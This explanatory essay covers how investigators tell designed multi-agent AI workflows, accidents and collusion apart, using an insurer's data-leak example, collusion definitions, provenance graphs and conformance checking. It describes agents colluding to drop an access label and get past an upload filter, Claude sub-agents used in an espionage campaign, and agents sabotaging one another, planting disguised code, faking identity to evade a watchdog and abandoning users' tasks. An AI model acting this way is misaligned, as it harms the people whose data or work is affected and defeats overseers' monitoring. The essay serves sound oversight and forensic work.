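# Telling Benign Multi-Agent Workflows Apart from Collusion in Harmful Action Sequences

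## One record of actions, three explanations

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, moving files or sending messages. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on a hacking operation from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes agents as systems that run in loops, chain tasks together and need a human only occasionally. Companies often run several agents at once. In a common arrangement, the system splits a job into parts, gives each part to a different agent, and passes one agent's output to the next, as on an assembly line. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaGPT and AgentVerse, two frameworks for building such teams, this way. A multi-agent workflow is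 a sequence of steps that several agents carry out towards one result.

Most such workflows do no damage. Sometimes the steps together cause harm, and a security team, a compliance officer or a regulator has to work out what happened. People may have designed and authorised the sequence. The steps may have combined by accident. Or the agents may have coordinated towards a goal that the people they work for did not want, which is collusion. All three explanations can fit the same record of actions, but they call for very different responses.

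### The insurer's log

Imagine an insurer that runs three agents overnight. One morning the log of their actions contains these lines:

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A | Gathers customer files in a shared folder |
| 02:25 | B | Merges the files into one table and drops the access label "internal" |
| 02:40 | C | Posts the table on a partner site |

The partner site is open to the public, so by morning anyone can read the customers' names, addresses and claims. But no single line of the record looks alarming, because agents at an insurer copy customer files all day, B's only job is to merge files, and C's is to post tables on that site.

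One explanation for this log is a designed workflow, in which a product manager wanted brokers to look up policies without a login. She wrote down the order of the steps, including the removal of the label, and her department approved it. The decision was bad and perhaps unlawful, but people made it, and the agents did what those people had set them up to do.

In another explanation, three teams each set up one agent without consulting the others. A collects files for an audit. B converts any file in the shared folder into a standard format that has no column for an access label. C posts any table without a label, because its team assumed that unlabelled tables were cleared for release. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they cause an accidental leak.

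In the last explanation, the insurer rates its agents by how many tables they get through to partners, and the site's upload filter rejects anything marked "internal". C leaves a comment on a file in the shared folder saying that tables without a label go through. B replies that it will drop the label from now on. A then offers to supply customer files, since they make the largest tables. The company's rules forbid all of this, and no person asked for it. The agents have colluded, although harming customers was never their goal. The log is the same as in the other two explanations because it records operations on files but not the comments attached to them.

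### Why harmless steps can do harm together

Theory and experiment both give reasons to doubt that someone or something must have planned the three steps just because they fit together neatly and caused damage.

A property is *compositional* if a system has it whenever every part has it. Safety is not compositional, just as ten parcels that are each within the weight limit can together overload a lift. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives this for a formal model of agents that send one another messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives the smallest case, which has three capabilities and a rule that whoever holds the first two obtains the third. At the insurer, the first is holding an unlabelled table of customers, the second is being able to post on a public site, and the third is being able to publish customer data. B has the table but cannot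 post, and C can post but has no customer data, so they can publish customer data only together. A diagram that records only pairwise links, of the form "this capability leads to that one", does not show the danger, because neither of the first two capabilities leads to the third by itself. Checking each agent separately therefore gives no guarantee about the group, however careful the checks.

*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures how often harm emerges from a series of individually plausible actions rather than from one plainly unsafe command. The rate averaged 21.0% across models, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6%, and was 28.1% on tasks involving information leakage. *SEAM* (2026) isolates the mechanism more sharply by leading an agent that operates a computer through a series of harmless screens, where only the combination of what they display makes the final action harmful.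 General-purpose open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the harm in a single sentence, the figure fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%, which suggests that the agents could mostly recognise the harm when told about it but often failed to infer it from the screens. The five proprietary models tested carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of them kept their rates low partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone.

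Both benchmarks concern an agent working alone, which makes them stronger evidence in the insurer's case. In *SEAM* one agent had every relevant fact on its own screens and still missed the connection, whereas A, B and C each saw only about a third of the relevant facts. B saw the label without knowing where the table was going, and C, which knew the destination, never saw the label. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for tracking data through teams of agents, calls a case *prompt-local* if the unsafe flow is visible within one agent's view and *cross-agent* if it becomes explicit only after someone joins up the messages, delegations and tool calls. The insurer's leak is cross-agent. Unconnected teams with reasonable rules should expect to cause this kind of harm from time to time, so its occurrence alone is weak evidence of a plan.

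### What counts as collusion

An investigator who wants to say "the agents colluded" needs a definition, and the literature supplies several that disagree about this very log.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate, define collusion as a subset of agents coordinating to steer the system towards outcomes that do not fit its intended objective. To make this measurable they turn to regret, the amount by which the chosen actions fall short of a reference outcome on a stated objective. In simplified notation, a group of two or more agents is collusive to degree Δ if

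$$F(\text{reference outcome}) - F(\text{observed outcome}) \ge \Delta,$$

where F is the score on the intended objective and Δ is a threshold above zero. Because nobody can usually compute the best possible outcome, the reference in practice is what the system produces in normal operation. Suppose the insurer gives 10 points for a useful table on the partner site and takes away 100 for exposing customers. A normal night scores 10. The night of the leak scores 10 − 100 = −90, so the regret is 100.

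The regret is the same whether B and C conspired or merely had badly matched rules, because the formula measures only the loss and not the coordination that the verbal definition requires. An auditor who applies the formula alone will therefore classify the accident as collusion. The designed workflow raises a different problem, because its regret depends on who writes F. If F is what the product manager approved, posting the table was the objective and the regret is zero, but if F comes from the company's privacy policy, the regret is 100 again.

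Economists have long argued about collusion, mostly over prices. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines it by the causal link between what one firm does now and what its rivals do to it later. Firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. For example, a seller might charge the high price as long as everyone else has done so, and drop permanently to the competitive price once anyone undercuts that price. High prices alone do not qualify, because firms could also get them by lobbying a government for a price floor, without any collusive arrangement.

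This test is demanding when applied to the insurer. The accident and the designed workflow both fail it, and so does the collusion history as told so far, because no agent punishes another. Suppose C ignores B's table whenever B leaves the label on. Whether that counts as punishment depends partly on what C loses by doing it. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, notes that if the responder loses nothing by responding to a deviation, the response may be plain self-interest, which most competitive markets show. A response that hurts the responder in the short term makes sense only as part of a longer strategy, so it is much stronger evidence of collusion. C loses nothing by ignoring a table that the upload filter would reject anyway. If C also refused B's harmless tables for a week, lowering its own score to discourage B from leaving the label on, Harrington's definition would fit.

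The opposite view defines collusion by its harm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) adopts a definition from Abada and colleagues, under which algorithmic collusion is a persistent outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without any human having designed them to. The reasoning is that customers pay the high price whatever strategy produced it, and some learning algorithms reach high prices without a punishment scheme. If applied to leaks instead of prices, which is a stretch, this definition would cover both the accident and the conspiracy, provided the leak recurred night after night. It would exclude the product manager's workflow, because a person designed that.

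Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) also leave intention out of their definition of collusion, along with secrecy, because the injury is the same without them. They say that two or more agents collude against a victim if a change in joint behaviour leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies this definition to language-model agents playing games, where scores make gains and losses easy to see. At the insurer, if the scores of B and C rise with every table posted and the customers count as players, the definition oddly classes all three histories as collusion, including the one with the manager's approval.

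Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that such a definition requires knowing what each agent values, and nobody knows whether language models have consistent values; the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, harmed an outsider and left no agent worse off. Their own definition has three conditions: the members of the group communicate, directly or through others; each takes an action that an outside party classes as harmful; and they would not have taken those actions without the communication. Testing the last condition requires rerunning events, which is often impossible, so they use a weaker definition that requires only that communication and harmful action occur together.

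This definition is closer to what an investigator needs, but it is hard to apply to the insurer's case. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication. B reacted to A's files and C to B's table, so even the accident nearly qualifies. It may fall short because the definition requires members to communicate with each other, and here information flowed only one way, from A to B to C. The second part of the definition also assumes that one can class each agent's action as harmful or harmless, which a chain of innocent steps prevents.

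*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also includes secrecy in its definition of collusion. It says agents collude when they secretly coordinate in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules and benefit themselves at the expense of others. By this definition, neither the manager's workflow nor the accident is collusion. The third history may not be either, since the agents made their arrangement in a comment thread that any employee could have opened.

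| Definition | Designed workflow | Accident | Agents' arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, regret formula | No, if the objective is what the manager approved | Yes | Yes |
| Harrington, reward and punishment | No | No | Only if an agent punishes departures |
| Bichler and colleagues, outcome | No | Yes, if it persists | Yes, if it persists |
| Zeng and Rudzicz, gains and losses | Yes, if the agents' scores rise | Yes, if the agents' scores rise | Yes |
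| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, secret departure from rules | No | No | Doubtful, since the thread was open |

Definitions also have to settle whose loss matters. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulates agents that run competing vending businesses. Its instructions for judging transcripts treat coordination on buying stock as neutral and coordination on selling prices as misaligned, though the messages might look much alike. The agents are tiny customers of large suppliers, who lose almost nothing when the agents coordinate on buying. But the agents are the only sellers at their location, so shoppers have nowhere else to go when they coordinate on prices. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem: the line between useful cooperation and collusion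 depends on context, which current detection methods handle badly.

For assigning responsibility, the most useful definition of collusion is coordination among agents towards an end that the people they work for did not want. It keeps the word "coordination" from Nakamura and colleagues and does not accept a loss as a substitute for it. It requires neither secrecy nor punishment, though either would be valuable evidence. Applying it takes more proof than applying any formula in the table.

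### Four facts that need separate proof

"The agents colluded" combines four claims: their actions were correlated, one influenced another, they shared an aim, and the aim was unauthorised. People readily infer the last claim from the first.

Correlation means that the actions occur together more often than they would if the agents acted independently. Logs from many nights can establish this, but one night's log cannot, because a single sequence has nothing to be compared with. Even a perfect correlation may come from a common cause, which is something the agents share that makes them act alike without affecting one another. If A, B and C run on the same model and receive the same nightly instruction to clear the backlog, they will all be busy on the same nights.

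To say that C's comment influenced B is to say that B would not have kept the label without it. To test this, the investigator needs a comparison in which the comment is missing, either from an earlier period or from an experiment. Influence alone does not separate the accident from the conspiracy, because in the accident, too, A's files set B to work and B's table triggered C, even though no agent was aiming for the result.

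A shared aim has to be inferred from what the agents wrote to each other and how they acted toward each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a strict test for one kind of case, taken unchanged from Shi and colleagues. Two agents check each other's work, and a language model reads their conversation to judge whether they agreed to approve each other. The second agent's statement of willingness has to respond to the first's, so neither two separate statements nor an unanswered proposal counts as an agreement. By that standard, C's comment in the shared folder would prove little without B's reply. Willingness can be much more common than agreement. Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret communication channel, described as unfair to the other players, which opened only if an invited partner also accepted. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30% of its offers led to an open channel, mostly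 because it kept inviting a Claude model that always refused.

Competition law ran into the same difficulty with people. American courts look for a "meeting of minds", but Judge Richard Posner, whom Dorner quotes, observed that parallel behaviour is equally consistent with conspiracy and with market conditions that let firms avoid competing without any agreement. Courts therefore give weight to overt communication. In a 2018 draft, Harrington explained that they need this standard because managers' strategies are hidden and communication reveals them. He argued that software is different because its strategy is written in the algorithm. That describes a pricing rule well but fits a language model poorly, because whatever strategy the model has is spread over billions of numerical parameters. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether such an agent meant to coordinate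 or reached a profitable state by accident. Even without proof, messages, behaviour under changed conditions and the models' internal states can still make one explanation more likely than another.

The agents' transcripts cannot settle whether the aim was unauthorised, because that depends on what people allowed. The evidence for that is in approvals, instructions, access rules and, above all, the declared workflow, which is the written or coded statement of which agent may do what, in which order and for what purpose. If the manager had signed off on the exchange between B and C, the same messages would be ordinary teamwork. An agent can also break a rule without a partner, which is misconduct and may be serious, but is not collusion.

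### When the plan belongs to a person

In one variant of the designed workflow, the design itself is malicious. A person deliberately uses the agents to carry out a plan that the agents don't know about.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's full report, the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Human operators picked the targets. A framework they had built then divided the work among Claude sub-agents, giving each a technical task that looked legitimate on its own, and tracked the state of the whole operation. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign,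 for instance to approve the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion or to decide which data to take.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson treats the campaign as a clear example of safety failing to carry over from single agents to a group. However, the four facts do not support calling it collusion. The sub-agents' actions were correlated, and there was influence, because the framework used the results of earlier tasks to shape later ones. But the shared aim belonged to the operators. Anthropic describes the sub-agents as working without access to the wider malicious purpose, and nothing in its account suggests they had an arrangement among themselves.

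The operators wanted this outcome, but Anthropic, which supplied the model, had forbidden it, and the victims had never consented. An investigator therefore has to say whose permission counts before calling anything unauthorised, and finding that somebody designed the workflow does not make it benign.

The same could be true at the insurer. A clerk who wants to make the customer data public could ask A for an audit bundle, ask B for a clean table and ask C to refresh the partner site. The log would have the same three lines, and each agent's transcript would contain a reasonable request followed by a competent answer. But all three requests would come from one account, in an order that no declared workflow called for, and this would reveal the clerk's plan.

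## Reconstructing the sequence and comparing it with the declared workflow

The insurer's log gives only a time, an agent and an action for each step. What gave the clerk away was the account behind the requests, which the log did not record. An inquiry therefore begins by completing the timeline. For every step, the investigator finds out who acted, what that agent had read beforehand, on whose instruction it acted and what permission it had. If the agents did make their arrangement in the comment thread, the completed timeline might look like this:

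| Time | Step | Had read | Instruction | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | C comments that tables without a label go through | The filter's rejection of an earlier table | None | Can write in the shared folder |
| 01:45 | B replies that it will drop the label | C's comment | None | Can write in the shared folder |
| 02:10 | A gathers customer files | Both comments | None | Can read customer files |
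| 02:25 | B merges the files and drops the label | C's comment, A's files | Merge files nightly | Can edit tables, but company rules forbid removing labels |
| 02:40 | C posts the table | B's table | Post tables nightly | Can upload, but company rules forbid publishing customer data |

The column showing what each agent had read can rule out explanations. If B never opened the thread, C's comment cannot have changed what B did. If B opened it, only a replay without the comment can test whether the comment affected what B did.

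The last column mixes what the software let an agent do with what a person had approved, and investigators easily confuse the two. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitoring system for teams of agents, points out that real systems often do not enforce rules about which agent may use which tool. B's ability to remove the label is therefore poor evidence that anyone had approved it.

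A reviewer can complete such a timeline only if the system kept the right records. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner et al., 2026) proposes a log format with separate entries for user prompts, the start and end of each agent's task, language model calls, tool uses and handovers between agents. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz et al., 2026), a method for measuring how harm spreads through a team of agents, also records what agents read from and write to shared memory. The insurer's comment thread works as shared memory, so such a log would include it.

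### Provenance graphs

A timeline shows the order of steps but not whether one depended on another. A provenance graph records those dependencies. Its nodes are agents, messages, files, programs and network addresses, and each link records one operation and its time, such as "B read this file at 02:21". The investigator starts at the harmful result and follows the links backwards. At the insurer, the trail runs from the public page to C, then to the table, then to B. From B, it leads only to A's files in the accident, but also to C's comment in the conspiracy.

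Security analysts first drew such graphs for ordinary computers. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, describes graphs that link running programs to files and network connections. These graphs can show that a program on the server changed a table, but not which agent asked for the change or what that agent had been reading. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) covers agents by extending W3C PROV, a standard for recording where data came from, to their prompts, responses and decisions.

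*Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MAScope, since renamed AScope, which links agent activity to operating system activity. It records each event's layer (agent or operating system), subject, operation, object and time. The system collects the agents' messages from application logs, and file, program and network activity from the operating system, then matches the two by time and shared identifiers. It ranks the resulting paths by how sensitive the data is and whether it went to a trusted destination. A language model then checks the riskiest paths against the user's original request, the confidentiality of the data and the authority of each agent.

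*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, gives an example in which a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent updates a script to match it, and a third agent runs the script, which sends private login keys to an unknown server. Each agent seems to be doing its job when viewed separately. The graph links the stolen keys to the script and the script to the document, where an attacker had planted the instructions. That finding would clear the three agents of collusion, even though their steps fitted together closely.

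To test MAScope, Wei and colleagues staged ten attacks in five applications and marked the true attack paths by hand. The system found 55 of the 72 nodes involved and wrongly marked only 2 others. It recovered 13 of the 23 complete paths, partly because it sometimes merged paths that met at the same node. This is a serious weakness for assigning responsibility, since finding whoever started a chain requires tracing it back to the beginning. Removing the graph lowered a combined score for accuracy and completeness in identifying nodes from 85.3% to 21.9%.

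They also tested MAScope without operating-system records, on 645 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. It flagged 284 of the 288 runs in which the attack succeeded, but also 81 of the 357 in which it failed. A simpler checker using the same evidence caught as many attacks with only 35 false alarms. MAScope had trouble distinguishing agents that had only seen a malicious instruction from agents that had carried it out. An investigator who finds that B opened the comment thread has to make the same distinction.

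SentinelAgent builds one graph from the system's configuration before anything runs, showing every interaction the design allows, and another from what the agents actually did. He and colleagues tried it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. In the email assistant, an attacker's message travelled from the inbox to a classifier, then to the agent that writes replies, and out through the mail sender. A permitted workflow takes the same route, so SentinelAgent could not detect the attack from the graph's shape and had to check what the messages contained and where the reply was going. It caught the attacks in both cases, but two case studies cannot establish an error rate. The tests of MAScope and SentinelAgent also measured success at finding attacks, which is easier than telling an attack from a bad design or an accident.

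### Measuring the distance from the plan

Once the investigator knows what happened, the next step is to compare it with the plan. Process mining, the analysis of business processes from their logs, has a method for this called conformance checking. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* that the method needs a log of what happened and a model of what should have happened. For a team of agents, the model is the declared workflow.

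One way to compare them is to turn the workflow into rules, such as "approval must come before posting", and count how many the log breaks. The leading method, alignment, instead looks for the permitted sequence that comes closest to the observed one and pairs up their steps. Suppose the declared steps are a, b, c, d and the observed steps are a, c, x, d. The best pairing is:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
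| Declared | a | b | c | – | d |
| Observed | a | – | c | x | d |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Step b was skipped and step x was inserted. Under the standard costs, which *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) sets out, a matching step costs 0 and a skipped or inserted step costs 1, so the total here is 2. To turn this into a score, one divides by the cost of the worst possible alignment, as *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) defines it. In the worst case nothing matches, so all four declared steps count as skipped and all four observed steps as inserted, at a cost of 8:

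$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst alignment}} = 1 - \frac{2}{8} = 0.75$$

A fitness of 1 means that the log follows the model exactly. Lower values are harder to interpret because different deviations can produce the same value. If the agents had done all the right steps in the order a, c, b, d, the cost would again be 2 and the fitness 0.75. But swapping two steps may be harmless, while replacing a safety check with an unknown action may not be. An analyst can account for this by giving some steps a higher cost. If b is a privacy check and skipping it has a cost of 5, the total in the original example rises to 6 and the worst case to 12, so the fitness falls to 0.5. The analyst should choose these weights before seeing the log, or they will reflect the conclusion the analyst already favours.

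Suppose the insurer's declared workflow has four steps: gather files, merge them with the label kept, have a privacy officer check the table, and post it. The agents gathered the files, merged them without the label, and posted the table. They skipped two declared steps and inserted an undeclared one, which makes 3 deviations out of a possible 7 and gives a fitness of about 0.57. But if the log records both ways of merging as "merge", the loss of the label, which is the detail that matters most, no longer shows. The only visible deviation is then the missing check, and the fitness rises to 0.86.

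The same log has a fitness of 1 when compared with the product manager's workflow, which includes removing the label. In the accident, there is no joint workflow to compare the log with, only three separate specifications, and each agent followed its own perfectly. The investigator therefore learns more from checking whether removing the label departs from anyone's specification, and whose, than from the fitness score.

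A model can also list forbidden steps. In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, Anderson and Reza (2026) ask designers to write down the steps a system must take and those it must never take, ideally before anyone builds it. They tried this on a small system in which requests had to reach a database through an intermediate service, never directly. They planted three kinds of deviation and sent 100,000 requests, of which 81,088 conformed. The method correctly sorted the failures into missing steps, forbidden steps and requests that took too long. At the insurer, a rule such as "never post a table containing customer names" would have made it clear that the company had forbidden the outcome, even if nobody had foreseen how it would happen.

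### What a good or poor fit shows

A perfect fit means that the agents followed the declared workflow, which may itself be harmful. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), whose *AgentLTL* system scores agents by the share of procedural rules they satisfy, warn that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe. For example, the Claude sub-agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign could have scored very well against their operators' framework.

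Steps can also occur in the right order but contain false data. In Rahman and colleagues' finance system, every transfer must pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks before approval. They simulated collusion by having one agent alter the account, another lower the risk rating and a third lower the fraud score. All the checks still happen in the right order, so aligning step names would not reveal the collusion. To detect it, the model must also specify the data each step should use and produce.

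A poor fit is just as ambiguous, because agents under no suspicion often depart from procedures. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. Each agent worked alone and so could not collude, yet average compliance ranged from 0.596 to 0.909. Most failures were errors in the order of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of runs even though its average compliance was 0.735. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that repeated the same task ten times produced on average between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tool calls, often with only minor reordering.

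Teams of agents vary too. Vu and colleagues applied conformance checking to 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop with four agents. The order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total, and the barista agent skipped its time estimate and then remade a drink, which the specification did not call for. Among similar orders, the barista estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. The runs show that a skipped step and an unexpected extra one, the pattern in the worked example, can come from a team with no hidden aim. They don't show how often such departures occur in business, because the workshop participants provoked some of the failures deliberately. Some departures are improvements, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) lists discovering better practices among the uses of conformance checking.

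The insurer's 0.57 is therefore hard to interpret until someone has scored the harmless nights. If those range from 0.5 to 0.9, the score for the night of the leak was ordinary. If they never fall below 0.95, something changed, and the investigator should look at each departure separately. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) first works out which obligations applied to the particular request, so a skipped privacy check doesn't count as a departure if the table was exempt. It then sorts departures into types that include omissions, wrong branches, ordering errors and extra actions. In the paper's tests, language models that judged the answer or the record of steps missed many planted failures. ContractEval found all of them when it had correct graphs of the expected and observed steps, but was less reliable when a language model had to extract the graphs.

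The departures most worth investigating are those that remove a safeguard and help a different agent. B's job is to merge files, and dropping the label doesn't help it merge them, but it does get C's upload past the filter. That pattern would justify reading closely what B and C wrote to each other, though a badly designed file format could also produce it.

### Evidence that people designed the sequence

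If someone argues that the sequence was a designed workflow, four kinds of evidence count for most:

- A specification dated before the event. Anyone can describe a sequence after seeing it in a log, but a matching description from the month before is very unlikely unless somebody planned it. The date should come from a version history that the workflow's owner cannot edit.
- A named owner who had the authority to approve the harmful step. The product manager had her department's approval. The clerk also had a plan, but no right to carry it out.
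- A stated purpose that the harmful step serves. Letting brokers look up policies without a login explains both the public site and the missing label. An audit would explain why A gathered the files, but not why C published them.
- Earlier harmless runs. If the agents had taken the same steps on forty previous nights with lists of branch offices, nobody invented the sequence to expose customers, and the investigator should ask why customer files entered it on the forty-first.

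Earlier runs are the weakest of these on their own. Three unconnected agents with fixed rules would repeat the same steps just as consistently, and so might colluding agents that had found a reliable way past the filter. A dated specification is much stronger if it covers the harmful step. A specification such as "Prepare tables for partners in any suitable way" shows only that someone wanted tables, because almost any log would conform to it.

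Without such evidence, a designed workflow is less likely, but that alone does not make collusion the best explanation. Unconnected teams also leave no joint specification, and many companies run agents that nobody has documented properly.

### Missing logs, shared accounts and late specifications

Conformance checking cannot distinguish a skipped step from an unrecorded one. In the worked example, suppose b happened while the logging service was down. The true sequence is then a, b, c, x, d, with one inserted step and a worst case of 9, so the fitness is 0.89 instead of 0.75. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) extends alignment to logs whose entries are uncertain. Even without special software, an investigator can calculate the score with and without the doubtful step and report both. The agents' written reasoning can also be missing. Vu and colleagues note that some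 models produce none, or produce it only under certain settings. Analysts can then see that an agent departed from the plan but not why.

When agents share credentials, the timeline can't show which of them took an action. If A, B and C all log in through one service account, the file server's records show only that the account dropped the label. Any of the three could have done it, as could an employee who knew the password. The permissions column also becomes useless, because every agent has the same rights. Sometimes the investigator can still identify the agent by matching a tool call in its transcript to a file operation at the same second.

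Names are not much more reliable than accounts for telling agents apart. Several copies of an agent may run under one name, and agents that message each other may choose their own names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that investigators tracing messages between OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case at first mistook one such name for a phase of a project.

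The hardest failure to notice is a specification written after the event, which can happen without any dishonesty. Anderson and Reza let engineers import a recorded run and edit it into a design, which is a convenient way to document an existing system. But a model made from the log of an incident will fit that log, so a fitness of 1 proves nothing. Prompts carry the same risk because anyone with access can change one in seconds and, as Vu and colleagues observe, they increasingly serve as the real definition of a process. If a developer adds "remove access labels" to B's prompt the morning after an incident to match what B already does, the conspiracy will look like a designed workflow. The investigator should therefore secure the prompts and their version history before asking anyone what the agents were supposed to do.

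## Ruling out common causes and accidents

The secured prompts also show what the agents had in common, such as an instruction to clear the backlog. Before treating a coincidence as coordination, the investigator has to work out how much coincidence these shared causes alone would produce.

### Why agents act alike

Two copies of a model given the same prompt behave far more alike than two employees given the same memo. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code (a separate working copy) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying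 the others but everyone does better if nobody does, all the agents betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered their own scores and would look in a log as if someone had given a signal.

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million estimates of hard-to-know quantities from 15 models, before the agents had any chance to communicate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Once the error shared across answers to each question was removed, the remaining errors in answers from the same run had a correlation close to zero. The agents' errors were similar because they found the same questions misleading in the same direction, not because they had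 influenced one another.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, though Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a family effect in their data. An investigator therefore can't dismiss a common cause just because A and C run on different models.

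Because people change prompts on particular dates, investigators can separate the effects of a shared prompt from those of a shared model by checking whether behaviour changed when the prompt did. *Form Without Function* (2026) made this comparison on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. When the instructions to agents changed, the volume of posts and the amount of spam changed too, but the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not. The paper attributes the volume and spam to the instructions, and the tone and vocabulary to the models. If A and C both switched to working at month-end on the day someone edited their shared prompt, the edit is the most likely explanation.

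A shared environment can also make independent agents look coordinated. Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads among agents and misbehaviour that a feature of their shared environment, such as a company's code repository, triggers in many agents separately. Both would appear in the log as a sudden change in many agents, but only the first involves contact between them.

### Harm from crowding and from conflict

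Similar agents can do a lot of damage without a common plan. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

The flood of repeated requests was probably an accident, though a security team could easily take it for a deliberate attack. An agent working alone has good reason to retry a failed request, and the flood left almost every job undone. An accident is the better explanation when each agent's action serves its own task without any help from the others and the combined result defeats all of their tasks.

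Agents can also harm a system because they are working against each other. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to move the same software from Python, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's watchdog program would leave it alone. Anyone reading the system's status reports would then have blamed the wrong agent.

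These agents influenced one another and their actions were correlated, but they had no shared aim. The damage came from contradictory instructions, and people were responsible for those instructions. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

Some of the peaceful endings come closer to collusion than the fighting does. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agents were coordinating towards an outcome that two of the three users had not asked for. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to step in, as an employer would hope.

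### A null model for two agents

A null model is a calculation of what the record would look like if the agents were not coordinating. Suppose the insurer has records for 200 working days. A exports customer files on 20 of them, C publishes tables on 20, and on 12 days they do both. If the two were unrelated, a tenth of C's days would fall on A's days by chance:

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{200} = 2 \text{ shared days}$$

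The investigator can run a permutation test to find out how surprising 12 shared days are. The test keeps A's dates fixed, assigns C's 20 dates at random among the 200 days, counts the shared days, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions with at least 12 shared days, which here is about two in a billion.

That rules out the idea that both agents pick their days at random, but nobody had a good reason to believe it in the first place. The insurer closes its books every month, and 20 of the 200 days are month-end days, the last two working days of each of ten months. Separating them gives a different picture:

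| Days | Number | A exports | C publishes | Shared days expected | Shared days seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end | 20 | 15 | 16 | 15 × 16 / 20 = 12 | 12 |
| Other | 180 | 5 | 4 | 5 × 4 / 180 ≈ 0.1 | 0 |

The calendar accounts for the whole overlap. To test this, the investigator shuffles C's dates again, but moves month-end dates only to other month-end days and ordinary dates only to other ordinary days. About three-quarters of these shuffles produce 12 or more shared days, so the observed 12 is not unusual.

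A and C are conditionally independent given the calendar, meaning that once we know what kind of day it is, knowing whether A acted does not help predict whether C did. On month-end days, A acts with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.8. If they act independently on those days, the probability that both act is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which matches the 12 days in 20 on which both acted.

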